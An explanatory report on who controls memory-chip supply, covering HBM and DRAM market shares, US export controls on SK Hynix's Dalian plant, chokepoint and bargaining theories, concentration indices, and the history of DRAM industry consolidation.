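# Whether firms or governments control the supply of memory chips and other semiconductor chokepoints

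## Memory chips, AI processors and what control means

Memory chips store the data that processors work on. Three companies make most of the world's supply: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, which is American. Governments don't make memory chips, but they can stop firms from selling chips or buying the machines that make them. SK Hynix, for example, owns a factory in Dalian, China, with a partly empty cleanroom (a dust-free hall for chipmaking machines), and it needs permission from the United States to fill the room with American machines. Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026) reports that, as of 4 December 2026, the United States had still not granted the licences, and Solidigm, SK Hynix's American subsidiary, had dropped plans for a factory in New York State that it had made conditional on them.

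It is not obvious who controls a factory in that position. SK Hynix owns and runs it, but the US government has a say in how large it may grow. Saying more requires knowing what the different chips do and who makes them.

### What the chips do

Chips divide roughly into logic and memory. Logic chips do computation, and include a laptop's main processor and the graphics processing units (GPUs) on which most AI runs. Memory chips store data, and the two main kinds are dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) and NAND flash. DRAM is a computer's working memory. Each of its cells holds one bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away in a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep rewriting its contents, and it loses them when the power goes off. NAND flash, which the Dalian factory makes, traps the charge and keeps data without power. It is slower than DRAM, and computers use it for storage.

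High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM made by stacking several dies, which are pieces of circuitry cut from a silicon wafer, and connecting them with vertical wiring. The stack sits right beside the processor instead of elsewhere on the circuit board. According to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), this placement lets the memory and processor exchange data over many more parallel channels while using less power. An AI accelerator combines a processor and its HBM in one part.

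People usually rate AI chips by how many calculations they can do per second, but a chip reaches that rate only when memory supplies data fast enough, and often it doesn't. A language model is a long list of numbers called weights, and in the simplest design the processor has to read all of them from memory to produce each word. Suppose there are 100 billion weights of one byte each, the processor can do 1,000 trillion operations a second, and the memory can deliver 4 trillion bytes a second. (These are round numbers, not the specifications of any product.) Each weight takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so the calculation for one word needs 200 billion operations and takes 0.2 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes 25 milliseconds, so the processor is busy less than one per cent of the time. Doubling the processor's speed would save 0.1 milliseconds per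 word, while doubling the memory's speed would save 12.5 milliseconds.

Operators reduce the problem by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the weights serves all of them. With the numbers above, they would need about 125 simultaneous requests before the arithmetic took as long as the reading, and each request adds its own data, which also takes up memory.

William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994, when processor speeds were rising much faster than memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data. More money depends on it now. Every major AI chip maker uses HBM, and AI Frontiers puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip. A firm that can only get an older generation of HBM will make a worse accelerator, however good its processor.

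AI data centres also need the other kinds of memory. They keep training data and saved models on NAND drives. AI agents, which carry out long tasks partly by running ordinary software, rely on general-purpose servers with standard DRAM. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that this demand makes cloud companies compete directly with phone and PC makers for factory capacity. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites estimates that data centres will take between 50 and 70 per cent of all memory chips made in 2026.

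### From wafer to data centre

Making an AI accelerator involves several firms, usually in several countries, starting with those that supply the manufacturing equipment. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography tools that print circuit patterns onto wafers. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan make many of the tools that deposit and etch layers of material on the wafers. Even CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, relies on equipment from all four.

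The memory maker uses these tools to turn blank wafers into DRAM dies, then stacks the dies. SK Hynix began high-volume production of HBM in 2015 at Icheon in South Korea. Its HBM exports still come from Gyeonggi, the province around Icheon, and from neighbouring North Chungcheong. Samsung assembles its stacks in South Chungcheong (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, iNews24). Micron is based in Boise, Idaho, but makes less than 2 per cent of its memory in the United States, according to CSIS. Most of its chip factories are in Taiwan, Japan and Singapore.

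Every stack has a logic die at the bottom, called the base die, which passes data between the memory and the processor. Samsung makes the base die for HBM4, the newest generation on sale, in its own foundry, according to *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). A foundry makes logic chips, typically to other companies' designs, and few memory makers own an advanced one.

Nvidia, in California, designs the most widely used AI processors but owns no chip factory. TSMC, the largest foundry, makes them in Taiwan. TSMC usually also does the advanced packaging, which places the processor and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon whose fine wiring connects them. However, 22 per cent of South Korea's HBM exports in September 2026 went to Malaysia rather than Taiwan.

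Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta then build the accelerators into servers for data centres. The largest buyers are the American companies Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, each of which is spending more than $100 billion on AI infrastructure, according to CSIS. Huawei's accelerators follow a Chinese version of the same route, except that the company has mostly used memory stacks it stockpiled from Samsung and, to a lesser extent, SK Hynix.

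HBM is a separate part until the packaging step, so a government can ban the sale of the memory stack without banning the sale of the processor, as the United States did to China in December 2024. Nvidia and the memory makers also depend on each other. Nvidia cannot ship an accelerator without memory, and when it adjusts the production schedule for Rubin, its accelerator that uses HBM4, the memory makers' volumes change too.

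### Who makes the memory

The shares below are based on revenue and come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026), except those for the third quarter of 2026, which are Counterpoint figures reported in 박 (2026), *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*. The HBM shares for the second quarter of 2026 add up to 101 because of rounding. The DRAM columns include HBM and add up to less than 100 because the table leaves out smaller makers such as Taiwan's Nanya.

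| Maker | HBM, Q2 2025 | HBM, Q2 2026 | DRAM, Q2 2025 | DRAM, Q2 2026 | DRAM, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix (South Korea) | 64% | 50% | 39% | 25% | 29% |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 15% | 33% | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| Micron (United States) | 21% | 18% | 22% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT (China) | – | – | 4% | 10% | 9% |

The three firms hold 100 per cent of the HBM market, rounded to the nearest per cent. AI Frontiers puts their share of HBM wafer production slightly lower, at 97 per cent, leaving room for CXMT, which makes an older generation of HBM. Popa (2026) reports in *CXMT to start AI memory production* that CXMT also planned to start limited production of the more advanced HBM3E by the end of 2026, though with only 20 to 30 per cent of its chips usable.

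The ranking of the three companies is much less settled than which companies are in it. Samsung more than doubled its HBM share in a year. The investment bank Bernstein estimates that Samsung overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter of 2026, with $8.7 billion of HBM revenue against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion. Bernstein based this estimate on Korean export statistics rather than company accounts, so it is weaker evidence than the table.

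The big three's share of total DRAM revenue fell from 94 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 87 per cent a year later, and nearly all of the difference went to CXMT. (CSIS still gives them 95 per cent of global supply, which looks like an older number.) Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports similar figures from a rival tracker, TrendForce, for the third quarter of 2026: 37.8 per cent for Samsung, 28.7 for SK Hynix and 20.6 for Micron, out of total revenue of $192.6 billion. Bernstein's two HBM estimates come to about a twelfth of that total, and adding Micron would bring HBM to perhaps a tenth. The comparison is rough because it combines different firms' estimates, but most DRAM revenue comes from ordinary DRAM, even in the middle of an AI boom.

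NAND supply is spread across more firms. Choi (2026), in *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*, gives Samsung 28 per cent of revenue, SK Hynix 19, the Japanese firm Kioxia 15 and China's YMTC 13. YMTC's share of the bits shipped was higher, at 16 per cent, because it sells cheaper products and fewer server drives. Revenue shares overstate how much of the supply comes from firms that sell the most expensive chips, so they are a poor guide to who could flood a market or cause a shortage.

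### Five decisions

Control is the ability to make another party act as it otherwise would not. It differs from market share, which measures sales. For memory chips, control means deciding who may buy them, what they sell for, how many are made, where, and with which generation of technology.

Different parties can control different decisions about the same factory. In Dalian, SK Hynix chooses its customers and negotiates its prices without Washington's involvement, but Washington has a great deal of influence over how many chips the plant makes and which generation they are. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department under secretary, told Solidigm's executives in October 2026 that the United States did not want to let more American tools into China to expand or upgrade capacity, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). SK Hynix says it would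 only be putting equipment into a room that already exists, as Nam (2026) reports in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, so the two sides disagree about what counts as expanding capacity.

Several parties sometimes share a single decision. Memory makers decide who can buy when they serve cloud companies before laptop makers, and the American government did the same when it banned sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China. Customers also partly determine prices. TrendForce finds that nearly half of DRAM purchases, by volume, now fall under long-term agreements with price ceilings.

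The word "otherwise" makes the definition hard to meet. A spokesperson for New York's governor came close to blaming Washington's delay for the abandoned plant there, but one of Reuters' sources also blamed a slowdown in the NAND market, where prices fell in November and TrendForce expects a surplus in 2027. If SK Hynix would have dropped the plant anyway, the delay changed less than it seems to have. The cleanroom in Dalian is a clearer case, because Solidigm evidently wanted the machines and did not get them. Its executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times between late August and early November and drafted several versions of the licence application.

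### Making a product and forbidding its sale

A chokepoint is an input that few suppliers control and buyers cannot readily replace. Marciniak (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that control of the chokepoints in AI's supply chain may give states and corporations a structural power that does not come directly from military strength. Control here can mean the ability to make a product or the ability to block its sale. SK Hynix, a Korean firm, can make HBM stacks. The American government cannot make them, and American factories produce very little memory of any kind, but the government can forbid the sale of SK Hynix's stacks to Chinese customers, even when they are made in Korea.

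A government can use the power to forbid to reduce chip output or redirect existing output to other buyers, but not to increase the world's supply. In 2026, nine American industry associations wrote to the Treasury and Commerce secretaries about scarce and expensive memory. According to CSIS, the electronics industry wanted, among other things, more capacity in the United States and allied countries and a share of existing capacity for consumer-facing firms. Export controls do little to add capacity, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron have all argued that federal intervention on prices or production would distort the market.

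Dalian and New York fit the same pattern. Washington could keep machines out of a cleanroom in Dalian, but that did not get it a factory in New York. SK Hynix tried to link the two in a bargain and got neither the machines nor the factory. The makers' power is also limited, because they can expand only with tools that others can withhold.

### Three positions a government can hold

The government that controls a chip factory may be that of the country where the firm is based, the country where the factory stands, or the country whose companies supply the tools. For a Korean firm's plant in Korea, the first two are the same. For the Dalian plant, all three differ. The owner is Korean, the site is in China, and the main toolmakers (Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA) are American, according to 권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스, 美 공장 건설 조건으로 中 장비 반입 허가 요구*.

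| Production | Firm's base | Factory's location | Home of major toolmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix, NAND in Dalian | South Korea | China | United States |
| SK Hynix and Samsung, HBM | South Korea | South Korea | United States, Netherlands, Japan |
| Micron, most of its DRAM | United States | Taiwan, Japan | United States, Netherlands, Japan |
| CXMT, DRAM | China | China | United States, Netherlands, Japan |

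A government's means of control depend on whether it is home to the company, the factory or the toolmakers. The company's home government regulates the company. South Korean authorities publicly expressed concern that listing Solidigm on an American stock exchange could hurt SK Hynix's shareholders, and in October 2026 the company put the listing on hold, though it cited market volatility as the reason. The host government controls the factory's land, power supply and permits, and can pay for part of its construction. The toolmakers' government can influence even a foreign company's factory abroad, because a chip plant needs new machines to grow and a steady supply of parts to keep running.

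The United States appears in the last column of every row, which largely explains why Washington has a say in a dispute about a Korean company's plant in China. But when a government in that position withholds tools, its own companies lose sales. Tokyo Electron gets 45 per cent of its revenue from China, and AI Frontiers credits Japanese lobbying with keeping CXMT off the Entity List, the American register of foreign organisations to which exporters may not ship controlled goods without a licence.

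## How to measure the power a chokepoint gives

Lobbying of this kind does not fit neatly with the best-known theory of chokepoints, in which firms build the networks and governments use them. Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, argue that global economic networks tend to run through a few hubs. Businesses create these hubs for commercial reasons, such as economies of scale, and other firms then find them costly to bypass. A state with authority over a hub can use it for political ends, by collecting information from whatever passes through (the "panopticon effect") or by cutting off an adversary (the "chokepoint effect").

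To both collect information from a hub and cut other countries off from it, a state needs the hub on its territory and laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. Farrell and Newman chose two cases that differ on the second requirement. SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels, carries payment messages for about 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its allies could read the messages and expel a country's banks, as long as they agreed. The United States had jurisdiction over the internet's hubs on its own and could collect information from them, but it had no domestic institutions for cutting another country off.

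HBM fits the theory fairly well, because three firms make nearly all of it. South Korea has jurisdiction over the two largest and over the factories where they stack their dies, so the theory predicts that Seoul could deny HBM to a buyer. Washington has direct authority only over Micron. To block sales by the other two, it would need Korean cooperation or control of some other hub, such as the American tools in Korean factories. Dutch and Japanese firms make some of the tools, so Washington would sometimes need their governments' cooperation too. The theory fits less well where more firms compete, as in NAND. Farrell and Newman exclude commodities that have many suppliers and need no network infrastructure.

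They also accept that a government may face "powerful domestic pushback", but they don't say which firms will push back.

### Firms with interests of their own

Chen and Evers (2023) argue in *Wars without Gun Smoke* that a firm's response to its government's economic statecraft depends on its place in the supply chain. High-value businesses do knowledge-intensive work that few others can do, and they earn most of the profit. Those in the dominant power tend to oppose its economic statecraft because they bear the cost. Low-value businesses in the rising power tend to cooperate with their government because they gain from its efforts to move them into better-paid work.

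In semiconductors, the dominant power's high-value firms are largely American. Evers (2024), in *Why the United States Is Losing the Tech War With China*, estimated that American chip designers contribute 54 per cent of the value added in production, and gave examples of firms resisting export controls. Nvidia had designed a chip for Chinese customers that stayed within the rules, and Applied Materials had allegedly sent tools to SMIC, a Chinese foundry, through third parties in South Korea. Evers concluded that the United States was unlikely to win because businesses would put profits before national security. This early forecast dates from January 2024, eleven months before the ban on HBM sales.

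For memory, Chen and Evers's argument implies that Micron and the American toolmakers will resist export controls while CXMT and YMTC work with Beijing. It does not directly predict what SK Hynix and Samsung will do, although they make about four-fifths of the world's HBM. Both do high-value work, but Chen and Evers write about the dominant and rising powers' own firms, and the Korean companies belong to neither power. It seems reasonable to guess that they would resist as well, since they lose Chinese sales just as an American firm would, but that would leave unexplained why they would ever obey the controls.

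### The most that a threat can extract

*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) traces power to the choice that a threatened government or firm faces. The target can keep the relationship going by complying with the other side's demands and accepting the resulting losses, or it can refuse and take the punishment. It complies only if it would lose less by complying than by being punished, a condition economists call the participation constraint. The difference between the two losses, called the slack, limits how much more anyone can demand.

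Suppose a memory maker earns $3 billion a year from Chinese customers and a foreign government tells it to stop selling to them. (The numbers are invented.) If the maker would lose its supply of tools and $20 billion a year in profit by refusing, it will obey, and the government could have demanded that it give up to $17 billion a year more. If the maker could replace most of the tools and would lose only $2 billion a year, it will refuse.

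A government can threaten one relationship to change another. Washington, for example, can threaten to withhold American tools to change who receives HBM. In *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger argue that a dominant country's power comes mainly from such "joint threats", which punish a target across several relationships for a refusal in any one of them. The target may be a firm, and the demand may go against the wishes of the firm's own government. The firm still complies voluntarily, in the narrow sense that it prefers complying to being punished.

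The constraint applies to a Korean maker, which has to decide whether to stop selling. It does not apply in the same way to a Chinese buyer, who goes without HBM whether or not Beijing consents, so the relevant measure for the buyer is the size of the loss. If Washington offered to restore supply in exchange for a concession, Beijing would have to decide whether to accept, and the size of the loss would limit what Washington could ask for.

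Substitutes reduce the target's loss and therefore the power. In an example from Clayton and colleagues, withholding ASML's lithography machines from China is a powerful threat only as long as China cannot buy or build something close. A target can also prepare. After seizing Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones, and *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives this as part of the reason the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Huawei has also prepared by stockpiling Korean memory stacks, though the stockpile will run out, while a domestic supplier such as CXMT might be able to keep producing.

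Threats encourage this kind of preparation more than offers of aid do. Defying a threat leaves the target worse off, so it has a reason to build an alternative before it needs one, while refusing aid leaves it no worse off. Clayton and colleagues conclude that a dominant country can sometimes do better by credibly limiting its own use of coercion, because other countries then have less reason to leave its network.

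Buyers can also threaten to stop buying, which works when the seller has few other customers. Sanctions on Russian oil and gas lost some of their force because China and India kept buying. So in a memory shortage, a threat to stop buying is weak because the maker can sell the same chips to someone else, while a threat to stop selling is strong. A glut would reverse this. The power a memory chokepoint gives therefore rises and falls with the industry's business cycle, even when market shares don't change.

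### Objections from political economy

The *NBER Macroeconomics Annual* published the 2025 paper with a response, *Comment* (Frieden 2026), by the political scientist Jeffry Frieden. Frieden accepts the bargaining framework, which he sums up as "linkage is leverage", but doubts that anyone can measure an important part of it, the weight a government gives to geopolitical aims relative to its people's consumption. Outsiders cannot infer this weight from what the government says or does, because the government may be bargaining. Economists might estimate what China loses without HBM and still not know how large a loss Beijing would accept before changing a policy.

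Frieden also points out that linkage hurts the country that uses it. An input that matters a great deal to the target may be especially profitable for the firms that export it, and they will lobby against losing the sales. The target will believe the threat only if it expects the government to withstand that pressure. Chen and Evers's reluctant companies are a source of such pressure. A toolmaker that earns more in China gives its government more power to hurt China by withholding the tools, but it will also fight the decision harder. Clayton and colleagues address credibility by arguing that a government which makes many threats over time has a reason to carry out a threat even when doing so hurts its own country, because other targets are watching.

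Clayton and colleagues used language models to search earnings calls and analysts' reports for firms' reactions to tariffs, sanctions and export controls. Western firms largely reported complying with American demands to sell less of certain technologies to China, and Chinese firms responded to semiconductor controls by doing more research and development at home. Chen and Evers would expect the Chinese response. The Western response fits their argument less well, but executives have an obvious reason to tell investors that they obey the law, and a company can comply with a rule while lobbying to change it.

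### Concentration by firm and by country

A common measure of a chokepoint is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition agencies call a market with a score above 1,800 highly concentrated. Albert Hirschman devised his version of the index, published in 1945, to study power between countries, after Nazi Germany had used trade to pressure its neighbours. Economists now use the index mostly for firms.

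For HBM in the second quarter of 2026, the calculation by firm is 50² + 33² + 18² = 3,913. SK Hynix and Samsung are both Korean, so the calculation by home country is 83² + 18² = 7,213. (Scaling the rounded shares to add up to 100 gives about 3,840 and 7,070.) The table repeats the calculation for two earlier quarters, using Counterpoint Research's shares.

| | Q2 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
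| SK Hynix / Samsung / Micron, % | 64 / 15 / 21 | 57 / 22 / 21 | 50 / 33 / 18 |
| HHI by firm | 4,762 | 4,174 | 3,913 |
| HHI by home country | 6,682 | 6,682 | 7,213 |

Over the year, the market became less concentrated by firm but more concentrated by country. Samsung took share from SK Hynix, which gave customers a more even choice between the two, but it also took share from Micron, which left customers more dependent on Korean companies.

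Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the index for each layer of the AI supply chain. HBM scores 4,174, advanced packaging 8,100 and leading-edge lithography 10,000. The HBM score is higher than 3,913 because Akimitsu applied the same method to Counterpoint's figures for 2025, and Samsung's share has grown since. The shares for the fourth quarter of 2025 give exactly 4,174.

The packaging score of 8,100 is the square of TSMC's share, which is about 90 per cent. Akimitsu leaves out the remaining 10 per cent because the source does not divide it between firms, so the score is a minimum. Lithography has the maximum score because ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits. HBM looks far less concentrated than packaging when scored by firm, but the gap is much smaller when firms are grouped by home country. Grouping raises HBM's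 score but barely changes packaging's, because one firm already dominates packaging. The two methods differ even more for developers of advanced AI models, which Akimitsu scores at around 500 by organisation and more than 5,000 by country.

Market shares based on revenue also change with prices. ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* reports that HBM prices fell over the year to the second quarter of 2026, mainly because the existing HBM3E generation became cheaper and HBM4 arrived late. A company that sells mostly older stacks can therefore lose revenue share without shipping fewer of them.

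### What a buyer loses

The HHI doesn't account for substitutes, which determine how much a threat can hurt. Economists often describe substitution with a single number, the elasticity of substitution (s). If one supplier's price rises by 1 per cent relative to another's, the buyer's purchases from it fall by about s per cent relative to purchases from the other. In the standard constant-elasticity model, s is the same at all prices.

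In that model, let P be the cost of one unit of the input when the buyer chooses the cheapest mix of suppliers. P raised to the power (1 − s) is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each term's fraction of the sum equals that supplier's share of the buyer's spending. If the buyer loses suppliers whose combined share is w, their terms disappear and a fraction (1 − w) of the sum remains:

new P^(1 − s) = (1 − w) × old P^(1 − s)

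Raising both sides to the power 1/(1 − s) gives

new P = (1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1)) × old P

The result holds only if s is above 1. At 1 or below, the buyer needs every one of its suppliers, so losing any one of them stops production.

Losing both Korean makers would remove about 82 per cent of HBM supply. Losing all three big makers would remove 97 per cent, if CXMT has the 3 per cent that AI Frontiers' estimate leaves room for. The table shows how much the cost of a unit of memory would rise in each case.

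| Elasticity of substitution, s | Losing 82% of supply | Losing 97% of supply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | +136% | +477% |
| 5 | +54% | +140% |
| 10 | +21% | +48% |

These figures are only an illustration. Nobody has established that s is 5 for HBM, and the 97 per cent is a share of wafers, whereas the formula uses shares of spending. The result also depends heavily on s. If s is 10, losing all three big makers harms the buyer less than losing only the Korean makers does if s is 5.

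The formula agrees with the one that Clayton and colleagues give for the loss from a threat not to sell, which is β/(σ − 1) × log(1/(1 − Ω)). Here σ is the elasticity, Ω is the share of spending that the threat would cut off, and β is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly output responds to inputs. Their loss is therefore β times the logarithm of the cost multiplier above. When Ω is 82 per cent and σ is 5, a quarter of log(1/0.18) is 0.43, which is also the logarithm of the multiplier, 1.54. Their Ω covers everything that a country buys, though, not just one component.

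The effect of a component's price rise also depends on the component's share of the finished product's cost. Akimitsu points out that gallium is such a small part of a chip's cost that even a large price rise would barely change it, so the danger is having no gallium at all. By contrast, AI Frontiers estimates that HBM makes up half of an accelerator's production cost. If that is right, a 54 per cent rise in the price of HBM adds about 27 per cent to the cost of the accelerator, and a 140 per cent rise adds about 70 per cent.

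The formula also shows why a small alternative supplier can matter so much. Clayton and colleagues stress that controlling 95 per cent of an input gives disproportionately more power than controlling 85 per cent. With s at 5, losing 95 per cent of supply raises the unit cost by 111 per cent, while losing 85 per cent raises it by 61 per cent. If the alternative grows from 1 per cent of the market to 10 per cent, the cost increase from losing every other supplier falls from 216 per cent to 78 per cent. Further growth to 20 per cent only reduces it to 50 per cent. By this measure, a Chinese maker with a tenth of the HBM market would already remove most of the threat, if it could supply as much as its customers wanted.

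The formula assumes that the buyer can purchase unlimited amounts from the remaining suppliers at the old price, which it probably could not do. On the same budget, a buyer who lost 82 per cent of its supply would have to buy 5.6 times as much from those suppliers, and one who lost 97 per cent would have to buy 33 times as much. A Counterpoint analysis published by GamesBeat in August 2026 found that demand for DRAM still exceeded supply, so memory makers have little spare output to offer a new customer. If the remaining suppliers had spare capacity and s were 5, a buyer who lost 82 per cent of its supply would still get about 65 per cent as much memory for its money. If they had none, it would get only the 18 per cent it already bought from them, or less if other customers outbid it.

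Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, model a short run of this kind. Prices stay fixed, suppliers ration their customers, and no supplier sells more than it did before the sanction. Some of the lost trade is never replaced. The elasticity between suppliers does not affect how the remaining supply is divided, because buyers have no spare supply to switch to. This model is a better guide than the constant-elasticity formula to the first months of a cut-off from HBM. The formula becomes more useful over the years it takes to build new factories.

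Bhattathiripad and Veetil use the same model to calculate the harm to each side if trade stopped between each pair of 80 economies. In the median pair, one country would lose more than four times as much as the other. In the model, the United States is the more powerful side in all 79 of its relationships, including the one with China. However, the model divides each economy into only 50 industries, so it cannot isolate a product as narrow as HBM.

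### Who can command the firm

Market shares and estimated losses are not enough to determine whether a government can make a firm stop selling. The United States had the internet hubs on its territory but lacked the institutions to cut another country off from them. It did get SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, to join its financial sanctions. A concentration index by home country would mislead in both cases.

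Measuring concentration by where firms are headquartered would mislead for HBM too. Korean firms hold most of the market, yet Washington banned sales to China. Grouping the makers by whose export rules they follow could change the score again. If all three follow American rules, the HHI is 10,000, the maximum. Whether they do depends on how far American law reaches and what a Korean company would lose by ignoring it.

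## Why DRAM production narrowed to three large firms

A government that wants to control the makers of DRAM now has to deal with three large companies, far fewer than it would have fifty years ago. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) lists 32 firms that sold DRAM on the open market between 1974 and 1992: 16 American, 10 Japanese, 3 Korean and 3 European. Only Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and Texas Instruments sold all seven generations of chip in those years, and none of the four makes DRAM today.

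One explanation for the narrowing is that the cost of making DRAM favours big producers. Another is that state support kept some firms in business while others closed. A government with enough money could add a fourth large maker if state support determined which firms survived, but it could do little if the narrowing was due to costs alone. China has been trying to add one since 2016.

### What a DRAM maker has to pay for

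Irwin (1996), in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*, describes DRAM chips from different makers as almost perfectly interchangeable, so a firm with higher costs than its rivals cannot make up for them by charging more. The chips also come in distinct generations. The 4K chip, which held about 4,000 bits, appeared in 1973, the 16K in 1976 and the 64K in 1979. Buyers move to a new generation once it costs no more per bit than the old one, and a firm that isn't ready to make it can lose its sales within months. Siebert and Zulehner assume in their model that a firm must earn back its research spending on each new generation to survive.

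Factories cost even more than research. According to the Potomac Institute's *Don't Forget About Memory*, a new memory plant costs more than $15 billion and should process at least 100,000 wafers a month. If the owner spreads $15 billion over five years, the plant costs $2,500 per wafer at full capacity and $5,000 at half capacity. Upgrades can then take more than a third of revenue every year. Between 2019 and 2021, Micron spent half its revenue on research and equipment and had an operating margin of 23 per cent. TSMC spent 53 per cent but had a margin of 40 per cent.

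Costs also fall with experience, mainly because yield improves. Irwin and Klenow report that as many as 90 per cent of chips can be faulty early in a generation's life, and fewer than 10 per cent later. At those rates, the number of working chips from a wafer with 1,000 dies rises from 100 to 900, and the cost per working chip falls by almost nine-tenths.

New factories take years to build. Firms order them when prices are high, so the extra chips from different firms arrive at the same time. They keep the factories running even if prices have collapsed, because most of the cost is already sunk. Irwin notes that output kept growing rapidly in the slump of 1985 while prices fell steeply.

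### How a glut removes the weaker firm

In a hypothetical example, firm A makes 1 billion chips a year. It spends $1 per chip on materials, labour and power, plus $2 billion a year on equipment, research and interest regardless of output, so each chip costs $3 in total. Firm B makes 400 million chips a year. It spends $1.20 per chip on materials, labour and power, and its fixed costs are $1.4 billion a year, so each chip costs $4.70 in total.

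| Price per chip | A's annual profit | B's annual profit | B's result if it stops production |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | +$2.00 billion | +$0.12 billion | –$1.40 billion |
| $3.50 | +$0.50 billion | –$0.48 billion | –$1.40 billion |
| $2.50 | –$0.50 billion | –$0.88 billion | –$1.40 billion |

At $3.50, A still makes money but B loses it. B would lose nearly three times as much by stopping, so it keeps producing, which helps keep the price low. At $2.50 both firms lose money, and savings start to matter. One good year at $5 gives A enough to cover four years of such losses, while B gets enough to cover about seven weeks.

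A DRAM maker leaves the market when it needs equipment for the next generation of chips and nobody will pay for it. A rich parent company, a bank willing to wait for repayment, or a government can prevent that, at least for a while.

DRAM makers can sell below cost without trying to drive out their rivals. *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (Flamm, 1993) models the production of 1-megabit DRAM with learning, economies of scale and limited capacity. For part of the chip's life, the price fell below common measures of average and marginal cost, even though no firm in the model was trying to drive out another. Flamm concluded that trade laws against selling below average cost would penalise normal competition.

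### How much a head start is worth

Experience could explain the narrowing if it gave the leader a lasting advantage. Irwin and Klenow tested this with quarterly data on each firm's shipments and the average price of each generation. They had no data on costs, so they inferred them from a Cournot model, in which a few sellers choose how much to produce and the price follows. In that model, a firm with a larger market share earns a wider margin. Under their assumptions about demand, a firm with 18 per cent of the market has costs equal to 90 per cent of the price. (This is cost after subtracting the future savings that come from making one more chip today.)

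They then related each firm's cost to its experience, E:

E = own past output + α × past output of other firms in the same country + γ × past output of foreign firms

Firms would learn only from their own production if α and γ were zero, and as much from a rival's chips as from their own if both were 1.

Cost fell by an average of 20 per cent each time experience doubled, with estimates from 14 to 29 per cent for different generations. The weights on other firms' chips, α and γ, averaged 0.28 and 0.32, so a firm learned about three times as much from a chip of its own as from another firm's. Whether the other firm was in the same country made no clear difference. Japanese firms did not learn noticeably faster than others, although many Americans at the time believed they did.

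Spillovers of this size greatly reduce the value of a head start. Suppose the industry has made 100 million chips of some generation, of which the leader made 40 million and a follower 10 million. With no spillovers, the leader has four times the follower's experience. That is two doublings, each of which cuts costs by 20 per cent, so the leader's costs are 36 per cent lower. With α and γ at 0.3, the leader's experience is equivalent to 58 million chips and the follower's to 37 million, and the leader's costs are only about 13 per cent lower.

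Most of this advantage also disappeared with the next generation. Irwin and Klenow found only two cases out of seven in which experience with one generation noticeably reduced the cost of making the next. Seven firms entered and five left between the 16K and 64K generations, and four entered and three left between the 64K and 256K.

The estimates have weaknesses. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for other causes of a steady fall in costs over time, the average learning rate dropped only to 18 per cent, but the rate for the 1-megabit chip fell to about 1 per cent. A later DRAM study, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after accounting for firms that make several generations at once. But *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026), which uses data on chip foundries from 2004 to 2019,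 estimates a learning rate of about 22 per cent and strong cross-border spillovers.

If these results still hold for DRAM, inexperience puts a late entrant at a disadvantage for a few years in each generation, but that doesn't explain why the same three firms keep winning. The cost of the next factory is a more likely explanation. A firm has to pay for it with profits from the last generation or with outside money, which has often come from governments.

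### The American exits and the 1986 agreement

American firms' share of the DRAM market fell from 70 per cent in 1978 to 20 per cent in 1986, while the Japanese share rose from under 30 per cent to 75 per cent. By the end of 1985, Micron and Texas Instruments were the only American firms still making DRAM to sell to others, though IBM made it for its own computers. Intel, whose first mass-produced product was a DRAM chip, was among the firms that stopped making it for sale. Most of those firms moved to other kinds of chip, and only Mostek went bankrupt.

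Irwin attributes much of the reversal to Japanese firms' heavier investment. Japanese chipmakers spent 28 per cent of their sales on factories and equipment between 1978 and 1985, compared with 16 per cent for American ones. They belonged to large electronics groups, often with ties to a bank, and kept investing through slumps in which American firms cut back. After the slump of 1974–75, American firms could not meet the recovery in demand, and Japanese firms had 40 per cent of the 16K market by 1979. Japanese firms gained again in the slump that began in 1981, taking 70 per cent of the 64K market within the year.

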